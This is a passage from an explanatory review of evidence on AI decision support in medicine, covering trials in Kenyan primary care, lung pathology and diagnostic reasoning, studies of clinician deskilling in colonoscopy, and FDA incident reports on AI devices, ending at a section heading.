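The reviewers saw only the clinicians' notes. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who always asked about allergies, but recorded the answer only when the software required it, would seem to have become more careful. This problem affects the ratings of history-taking most, where errors fell by 32%, and should matter less for the choice of drug. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

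At first, clinicians often left problems that the tool flagged uncorrected, partly because the software was slow. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Treatment errors were only 4% less common in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to about 20%, and the reduction in errors grew.

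In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died during that first month. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the silent version had flagged that the heart and lungs needed closer examination.

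### Whether clinicians learned from the alerts

Clinicians with AI Consult also seem to have made fewer mistakes before it alerted them. The share of their visits in which the software rated at least one part of the record red on its first assessment fell from 45% to 35% over the study. In the group that never saw the alerts, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. The decline also appeared when Korom and colleagues looked only at the patient's history, which suggests it wasn't just due to early alerts about the history improving later decisions in the same visit.

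This is evidence that clinicians learned, but it is unclear how much they learned from the tool. The same clinicians received coaching during the same weeks, which may explain much of the improvement. It is also unclear what they learned. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, for example, so some of the improvement may have come from filling in more of the record. Nobody tested whether clinicians kept the improvement without the tool, or whether it extended to illnesses the tool had never flagged. Still, the result counts against the assumption that working with AI must make clinicians worse.

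### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reducing the errors found in patient records would also help patients, using nearly the same tool at Penda's 16 clinics. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

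Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585.

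Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Reviewers did rate the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group, with the odds of a better rating about 70% higher. As in the earlier study, they were judging notes, and the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so the higher ratings may not reflect better care. But even a real improvement in care might not have reduced treatment failures. Many illnesses seen in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, and two weeks is too short for better blood pressure control to prevent a stroke.

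Return visits are also an odd measure of quality. In the earlier study, patients whom reviewers judged to have received inappropriate drugs were less likely to look for care elsewhere than other patients (7.9% vs. 12.3%). This suggests that patients who are rightly refused an antibiotic may be dissatisfied and go to another clinic.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. Since nearly all the advice was sound, these clinicians probably erred more often by failing to follow good advice than by accepting bad advice.

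The review of alerts could not include problems that the software missed. Korom and colleagues describe three such cases from Penda's safety reports. In one, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and the AI did not suggest a safer alternative.

Rare harms are harder still to rule out. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (hospital admissions and deaths), and reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. But finding no AI-attributed events among 4,693 patients is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,560. At that rate, the AI would account for roughly 250 admissions or deaths over the 400,000 visits Penda handles each year. This is an upper limit, and the actual number may be zero. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

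The results may not carry over to richer countries. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes the research team as saying that this still needs testing where standards of care are already high. An experienced doctor may gain less from correct advice, which would lower $g$, but may also reject more of the wrong advice.

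### Eight pathologists and 658 lung cases

A trial in lung pathology gives separate values for $g$ and $l$, which none of the Kenyan results do. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, once with an AI's answer and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the pathologists started with the AI. The tasks included telling cancer from harmless tissue during an operation and working out where a tumour had spread from.

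Pathologists' accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. Less experienced pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points and senior ones 4.4. The AI alone was right in 97.7% of cases, so it was wrong about only 15. The table divides the 5,264 pairs of readings by whether the AI was right. Some entries were calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
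| Pairs of readings | 5,144 | 120 |
| Correct without AI | 4,347 (85%) | 34 (28%) |
| Wrong without AI, correct with it | 473 | 4 |
| Correct without AI, wrong with it | 20 | 12 |
| Correct with AI | 4,800 (93%) | 26 (22%) |

Pathologists went from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 32 pairs, or 0.6%. The AI had been right in 20 of those, so the change probably reflects ordinary variation between two readings of the same slide. In the other 12, the pathologist adopted the AI's error.

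The 0.6% loss is small mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. When it was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it, the pathologist switched to the AI's answer 12 out of 34 times (35%). The loss would therefore probably be larger at a hospital with a less accurate tool.

The table gives a net gain of 8.8 points when the AI was right and a net loss of 6.7 points when it was wrong. By the formula, the tool would help as long as it was wrong less than 57% of the time. This high threshold is weak evidence that the tool is safe, since the loss was small only because the AI failed on hard cases, which pathologists alone got right just 28% of the time.

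If drift made the AI fail on ordinary cases, pathologists would have far more correct answers to lose. If they would get 85% of those cases right alone and still gave up 35% of their correct answers, wrong advice would lower their accuracy by about 30 points, and the limit would drop from 57% to about 23%. The 23% limit is rough because the 35% comes from only 34 pairs of readings.

The AI was still far from either limit in the trial, but its accuracy varied between hospitals. When Guo and colleagues tested it on surgical specimens, its AUROC for distinguishing tumours that began in the lung from those that had spread there was 0.09 lower at one outside hospital and 0.12 lower at another than at the original hospital. A fall in AUROC does not translate directly into an error rate, so each hospital would have to measure the AI's error rate on its own cases.

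### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

The pathologists did worse with the AI than the AI did alone. This pattern first drew wide attention in a small trial of GPT-4, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

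Part of the explanation may be that the researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own questions and had not been trained to do so. The trial used a 2023 model and six cases, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader, Harvard-led comparison using OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through a problem at length before answering. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%. Doctors in an earlier study of the same cases scored 34% with ordinary resources and 41% with GPT-4.

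Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The o1 model and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other doctors graded the lists and could almost never tell which came from the AI. The table shows how often the lists included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
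|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The AI's advantage was largest when patients had just arrived and the least information was available. Both the AI and the doctors worked only from text, so the doctors could not see how ill the patient looked. In a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss. The comparison also did not test deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home, which takes much of emergency doctors' effort. Brodeur told eWeek (*OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*) that a model might name the right diagnosis and still suggest needless tests that could harm the patient.

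OpenAI has since replaced o1, and newer systems show the same gap on harder tasks. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 250 doctors in China wrote treatment plans for patients whose cancer or other illnesses ruled out a standard approach. A panel of 20 specialists had listed what a good plan for each patient should cover. The doctors' plans scored 53 out of 100 without help and 66 with an AI system called MCE. The system's own plans were shorter but scored 19 points higher than those of the doctors using it.

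A third group of plans, whose writers had reference material from the same knowledge base as MCE but not its proposed strategies, scored 61. More than half of the benefit may therefore have come from access to the right information. The score also measures whether a plan mentions the expected points, which suits software that covers every item. A higher score doesn't show that patients would live longer. Some of the researchers worked for the company that developed MCE.

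The following table compares these results with those from lung pathology. The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | The same AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh: diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Brodeur: next steps in care, GPT-4 | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Guo: lung pathology | 83% | 92% | 98% |
| Wang: lung cancer plans | 53 | 66 | about 85 |

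### Should clinicians simply defer?

If the AI alone does better than doctors who use it, doctors on average make the result worse when they depart from its answer. In the lung trial, the pathologists' final diagnosis differed from the AI's 371 times. The AI was right in 344 of those cases, the pathologist was right in 26, and both were wrong in one. If the pathologists had always deferred to the AI, they would have made 120 errors instead of 438.

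The pathologists also could not have improved much by choosing when to overrule the AI. They were best at spotting its mistakes when deciding from a biopsy whether a tumour had started in the lung. On that task, they reached the right diagnosis in 13 of the 24 readings in which the AI was wrong, but a wrong diagnosis in 99 readings in which it was right. The AI's answer therefore gave patients a better chance of a correct diagnosis from these slides, and following it would not have been a lapse in the pathologist's reasoning.

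The usual objection to deferring to the AI is that someone still has to recognise when it fails. Guo and colleagues knew it was right 97.7% of the time because they had reference diagnoses, which a hospital using the tool would not have for new patients. Pathologists who were right 83% of the time alone would make fewer errors by deferring as long as the AI's error rate stayed below 17%, far above the 2.3% in the study. But if they always deferred, their diagnoses would match the AI's, so comparing the two would not show that its error rate had passed 17%.

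Others expect technology to make the old skills unnecessary. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

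The comparison is encouraging but incomplete. A surgeon can often tell from bleeding on the screen that a keyhole operation is going badly, whereas a wrong diagnosis may look exactly like a right one until the patient fails to improve, and sometimes even after that.

The two positions are compatible if some people defer to the AI and others check it. A pathologist can sensibly follow a well-tested AI on a given slide while the hospital has colleagues diagnose a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. If those colleagues began to disagree with the AI more often, the hospital would have a reason to investigate. This requires the hospital to keep enough people who can diagnose without the software.

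## Evidence on whether clinicians lose skill

Nearly all studies measuring whether clinicians keep their unaided skills after using AI are about colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything that resembles a growth. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

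### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that began using a detection tool in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the tool on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

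Before the AI tool was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined. Adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

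Whether patients were harmed is less clear. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate in both periods, roughly 6 per 100 colonoscopies. But they found only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, so the study could have missed a moderate decline in detection.

### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received the tool, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have caused the decline. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. Most of the second period came after that date. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

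Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the figure of 795 leaves out the screening colonoscopies the centres had also been doing, so their total workload may have grown much less than it appears from these numbers.

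A change in the patients is at least as plausible an explanation as a loss of skill. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, so known differences in these don't explain it. But the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in 37% of cases, so the researchers could not adjust for it in those cases. If patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas, doctors would have found fewer even without losing any skill.

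The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period fit this explanation. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of them, also below the earlier 28.4%, although such tools normally raise the rate. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Both rates in the second period could have been lower because the patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had lost skill and the tool only partly made up for it. The Polish data cannot separate these two explanations.

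Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second reading. They add that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI will exaggerate the tool's benefit. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without knowing, for each trial, whether the doctors in the comparison group had also used AI. Zhou also points out that the Polish records did not include how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, and doctors who hurry this step find less.

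The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The smaller drop could be chance. There is no obvious reason AI would harm women's skill more, and with only five women, the larger drop may reflect a few individuals or one centre. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why rates fell most at those two centres, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall at all four.

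### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if the tool caused the whole decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. In an eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when a detection tool was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the tool to draw a box may search the same way when it is off.

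Patients are no better off if a clinician's lapse comes from habit rather than lost skill, but the remedy differs. A reminder to search the whole screen might be enough to correct a habit, while a clinician who has lost the skill needs practice.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. The study measured neither skill, so it provides no evidence that the doctors improved at anything in exchange. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the original researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

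### What happened when Norwegian doctors gave the tool back

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without an AI detection tool, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory report. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

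| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after the tool was removed as before it was introduced. The odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the tool. Their apparent gain afterwards, from 31.9% to 36.3%, disappeared after adjustment (odds ratio 1.03). The unadjusted rate rose partly because three doctors with below-average rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, which gave the stronger doctors' results more weight.

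Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any decline may be temporary. A temporary decline fits a change of habit better than a loss of skill. Nobody has tested this directly by taking AI away from a group whose unassisted detection has fallen and checking whether it recovers.

### Three years in Japan

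Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that put computer-aided detection in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The same doctors worked in both kinds of room.

To see whether performance was changing, they used cumulative sums. In its simplest form, the method keeps a running total for each doctor,

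$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - t),$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the doctor found an adenoma in colonoscopy $i$ and 0 if not, and $t$ is a target rate. With a target of 25%, each success adds 0.75 and each colonoscopy without an adenoma subtracts 0.25. The total of a doctor who finds adenomas in 30% of patients climbs by about 5 points for every 100 colonoscopies. If the doctor's rate later drops below 25%, the line turns downwards.

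Okumura and colleagues found no such decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors whose rate was at least 25% before the tool arrived kept improving without it, and those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

This makes a large loss of skill over three years less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Doctors often improve over three years anyway, so AI could have slowed their progress without causing a decline, and the study had no comparison group working entirely without AI. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. That averages about 44 unassisted colonoscopies each in the analysis, too few to tell whether any individual got worse. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes the findings but notes that the tool's developers were on the study team and that the study covered a single centre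 and included no beginners.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that in the same data, doctors found more invasive cancers and more high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, in the rooms without AI. Henry and East suggest that the tool draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres, too large for a detection tool to make much difference, and that hidden differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. The reply gives cancer rates of 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it, but the counts were 31 and 16, which would be 1.3% and 0.7% of patients. The percentages seem to be shares of the growths found. If so, they exaggerate the AI group's shortfall, because its total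 included more small growths. The counts of high-grade adenomas were nearly equal, at 79 and 72.

The gap in cancers is still larger than chance would usually produce. If it comes from differences between the patients, as argued in the reply, then the matching was imperfect, and the steady detection rate in the rooms without AI may also be partly due to which patients were examined there.

### No study has tested physiological reasoning

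No published study appears to have measured clinicians' physiological reasoning before and after a period of AI use. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and discusses only the Polish study as evidence on unassisted skill after exposure to AI. The review was selective and left out the Japanese and Norwegian studies, which also concern colonoscopy, so it can't rule out the existence of other studies.

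Finding growths during colonoscopy is a visual skill, so applying the colonoscopy findings to physiological reasoning is an extrapolation that could overstate or understate the loss of skill. A detection tool does the same task that the doctor might forget how to do, whereas a sepsis score leaves the clinician to explain the illness and so get practice. A language model that writes out the mechanism and the treatment plan takes over much more of the reasoning. A decline in reasoning would also be harder to notice than a decline in detection, because hospitals routinely count adenomas but not how often doctors identify the right mechanism.

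The closest evidence on mental rather than visual work comes from outside medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This suggests that people can forget a procedure when software carries it out for years. The accountants had used their system for much longer than the period covered by any of the colonoscopy studies.

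Researchers could test this directly in medicine. They could give clinicians written cases like that of the woman with a blood pressure of 82/48, ask what fluid or norepinephrine would do to the patient's circulation, and repeat the test with new cases a year later. If a randomly chosen half of the hospitals installed the software in the meantime, researchers could compare the change in scores there with the change at hospitals without it.

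### Trainees who never do the task alone

Trainees who rely on AI may never gain the reasoning skills that experienced doctors risk losing. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, made this argument in *The Guardian* in August 2026, according to *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A trainee asked for possible diagnoses used to struggle, produce an incomplete list and learn from what was missing, sometimes with embarrassment. Now a chatbot can give the trainee a nearly perfect list at once. Bajaj and Sakran think a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may relearn it, but one who never learned may not be able to.

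Their argument relies on something like the generation effect, in which people remember material better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. The psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named it in 1978, after experiments in which people either read pairs of related words or supplied the second word from its first letter. They later remembered more of the words they had supplied. Remembering a word is far simpler than learning to diagnose, but in the experiments that Schmidt and Mamede summarise, students who explained each finding aloud showed a similar benefit.

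A trial at the AI company Anthropic, which Lenharo also describes, comes closer to a trainee using a chatbot. The researchers gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task and had half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is roughly what a doctor does when checking an AI output. But this was one short task in another profession, and the quiz could not show whether the engineers would have caught up with more practice.

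The evidence from medical trainees is more favourable to AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six Polish doctors who had just finished learning colonoscopy, three with an AI detection tool and three without. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies they did on their own, all without AI, those who had trained with the tool found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The doctors trained with the tool also found more flat growths of an easily overlooked kind (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They seem to have spent about a minute longer on the inspection, although the time was missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look carefully.

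The study gives a confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points for the difference in adenoma detection, but calculates it as if each of the 6,000 patients had a different doctor. Each group had only three doctors, and they were not assigned at random. Detection rates among trainees range from 14% to 36% in research that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, so a 5-point gap could easily come from which doctors were in each group.

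Studies of AI as a teaching aid also report gains. *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice Education*, which combined studies of nursing students, found that teaching with AI improved critical thinking by 0.43 standard deviations. That would put the average student taught with AI ahead of about two thirds of those taught without it. In *Application of an AI-enhanced interactive virtual clinical reasoning training system*, orthodontic residents who trained with an AI system analysed cases better than those taught in small groups, but the researchers tested the residents only immediately after the training.

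These results don't settle the concern about never-skilling, because a program designed to make students think differs from one that gives a diagnosis during a busy shift. Trainees can use the same chatbot either way. The German general practice trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* often said they formed their own hypotheses first and then used AI to challenge them. This would preserve the benefit of producing an answer oneself, if they actually do it when they are tired or behind schedule.

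### Intact skills that no longer fit the disease

Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that doctors can keep all their skills and still become less competent, because the diseases they learned to recognise are being redefined. The argument is about precision medicine, which groups patients by molecular and computed differences to choose their treatment. AI is one of the main tools for grouping patients this way, but Germenis does not claim that AI in general has this effect.

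1. Doctors learn medicine through fairly stable disease categories. These determine what they notice and which findings they connect.
2. Precision medicine divides patients differently. It splits one disease into several by their molecules, links diseases that used to be separate, and treats a raised risk as a condition before the patient has symptoms.
3. Some of the new groups come from algorithms and are useful for choosing treatment without explaining the illness.
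4. A doctor trained on the old categories may therefore perform as well as ever by the usual standards and still not know what to make of the patient.

Software might sort patients with sepsis into four groups because those in the second group tend to do better on a particular drug. A doctor who is excellent at recognising sepsis would have no training in recognising that group, and might be unable to explain to a patient what being in it means. Testing that doctor with the software switched off, as the colonoscopy researchers did, would show no loss of skill.

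One objection is that medicine has always revised its categories and doctors have learned the new ones. Germenis accepts this but thinks the changes now come repeatedly and directly affect treatment. The article is philosophical and has no data on how often doctors are caught out in this way. "Deskilling" is also a debatable name for the problem, since the doctor has not lost any skill.

Knowledge of physiological mechanisms may remain more useful than memorised patterns when some diseases are reclassified. If two cancers in different organs depend on the same faulty growth signal, a doctor who understands the signal can see why they are treated alike, while one who knows only the typical picture of each cancer cannot. Such knowledge helps much less with a group that an algorithm has found and nobody can explain.

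### What clinicians fear

Surveys show that many clinicians are concerned about losing skills, which is not evidence that they have lost them. In a 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells clinical decision support, 77% of US doctors and 70% of nurses said they were concerned about deskilling. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* puts the figure for patients at 68%. Patients have no clinical skills to lose, so the question was probably about clinicians in general rather than the respondents' own abilities.

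According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns*, the survey's definition of deskilling combines overreliance on AI with a reduced ability to spot its mistakes. A doctor who worried only about colleagues following bad AI advice could therefore have been counted as worried about lost skill. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 88% of doctors in the AMA's survey were at least mildly concerned about AI-related skill loss.

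Rachael Bedard, a doctor who uses AI all the time, worries about its effect on students and residents in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026). Residents interviewed for *Resident Physicians’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Implications for Medical Education* also feared that routine use of decision support would erode reasoning based on how disease affects the body, which they considered essential to being a doctor. They may be right, but people are poor judges of changes in their own abilities, and interviews cannot detect such changes.

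### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some of the lost skills may not matter. Chehade gives the example of surgeons who no longer need to open the abdomen. Van de Sande and colleagues compare working with AI to using a calculator or an autopilot, but they think it is safe to lose a skill only if the institution keeps the abilities people need when the software is missing, faulty or misleading, for instance by scheduling work without AI. Eric Poon of Duke Health, whom Tanner also quotes, thinks hospitals have to decide which skills to retain, and observes that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

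Whether it makes sense to give up a skill depends partly on how well the tool replaces it. In Poland, doctors using AI found fewer adenomas than they had found without it a few months earlier, so if the decline in their own skill was real, the tool did not make up for it. Experienced doctors in Norway found no more with the tool than without it, so their patients would have gained nothing if these doctors had become less vigilant. Less experienced doctors in Norway did find more with AI, but they had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so their results don't show how well the tool would work for someone who had never learned to search without it.

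## Incident reports, recalls and investigations

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of patients harmed or put at risk by medical devices, including those that use AI. Very few of these reports describe clinicians harming patients by following wrong AI outputs, partly because of what the law requires people to report.

### Who has to report a problem

Manufacturers bear most of the duty to report. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the agency once it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

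Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics have narrower duties, which don't apply to doctors' offices. If they suspect that a device contributed to a death, they must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They normally report a serious injury only to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions, although staff can. A hospital that noticed its sepsis score missing more patients than before would therefore not have to tell the FDA unless it suspected that the score had contributed to a death.

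The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. It publishes them in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database, with a description of each event and a label of death, injury or malfunction.

The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to work out how often a device fails, whether it is getting worse or how it compares with another device. Many events go unreported, and nobody records how often clinicians use each device. For example, a product with 5 reports from 10,000 uses has ten times as many reports per use as one with 50 reports from a million uses.

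A report also does not establish the cause of an incident. The person who files it may be mistaken, the FDA may be unable to confirm that the device was responsible, and the manufacturer can file a report while denying that its product was at fault.

### What the reports on AI devices describe

MAUDE has no label for AI, so researchers start from a list of AI devices and search for matching reports. One team, which took its list from seven journal articles and a database run by the American College of Radiology, found 266 reports about 25 machine learning devices, filed between 2015 and October 2021. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of them. Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 218 of the 266 (82%). In 203 of those 218, the device captured no data at all, so poor data could not have misled the algorithm. Most of these failures were mechanical,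 such as a broken part or a scanner arm that moved by itself. The other 15 reports described faulty data, such as images with artefacts. Of the 266 reports, 25 described a wrong result from the algorithm.

Only 18 reports attributed the problem to the way people had used the device, but ten of those (56%) described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports (13%) that attributed it to the device itself. This comparison may exaggerate the danger of misuse. Manufacturers have to report some malfunctions that harmed nobody, but usually nobody has to report a user's harmless mistake, so many of these mistakes are probably missing.

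In some cases of misuse, people read too much into a correct output. Five people used a home heart monitor while having a heart attack, and it showed a normal heart rhythm. The monitor was designed to detect irregular rhythms, and a heart can beat regularly while a blocked artery deprives part of its muscle of blood. One person said they had delayed seeking emergency care because of the result. But all five were patients, who could not be expected to know the difference between a normal rhythm and an adequate blood supply as a doctor would.

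The report that came closest to describing a clinician following harmful advice concerned software that recommends insulin doses. An anonymous reporter wrote that the software was lowering patients' blood sugar twice as fast as at other hospitals, that some patients needed breathing tubes, and that one died. The manufacturer could not confirm any of these events.

Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI. Another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell.

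Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood sugar meter accounted for 594 of them (63%). The researchers write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but their table gives only 82% for the four product types with the most reports. With either figure, the reports provide little information about most AI devices.

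They also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 reports stated where the event took place, and about a third gave no date. Two were labelled as deaths, but one death was unrelated to the meter, and nothing indicated that the meter was involved in the other.

One of these reports did concern a wrong diagnostic result. In January 2019, a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a scan to assess blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a further scan showed that the result was wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow traced the error to one of its analysts, not the software. Babic and colleagues therefore consider it inaccurate to record the event as an injury from the device. But the patient's doctor would have received the same wrong result whether the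 error came from the analyst or the software, and the report does not establish how much the doctor relied on it.

### Why manufacturers recall AI devices

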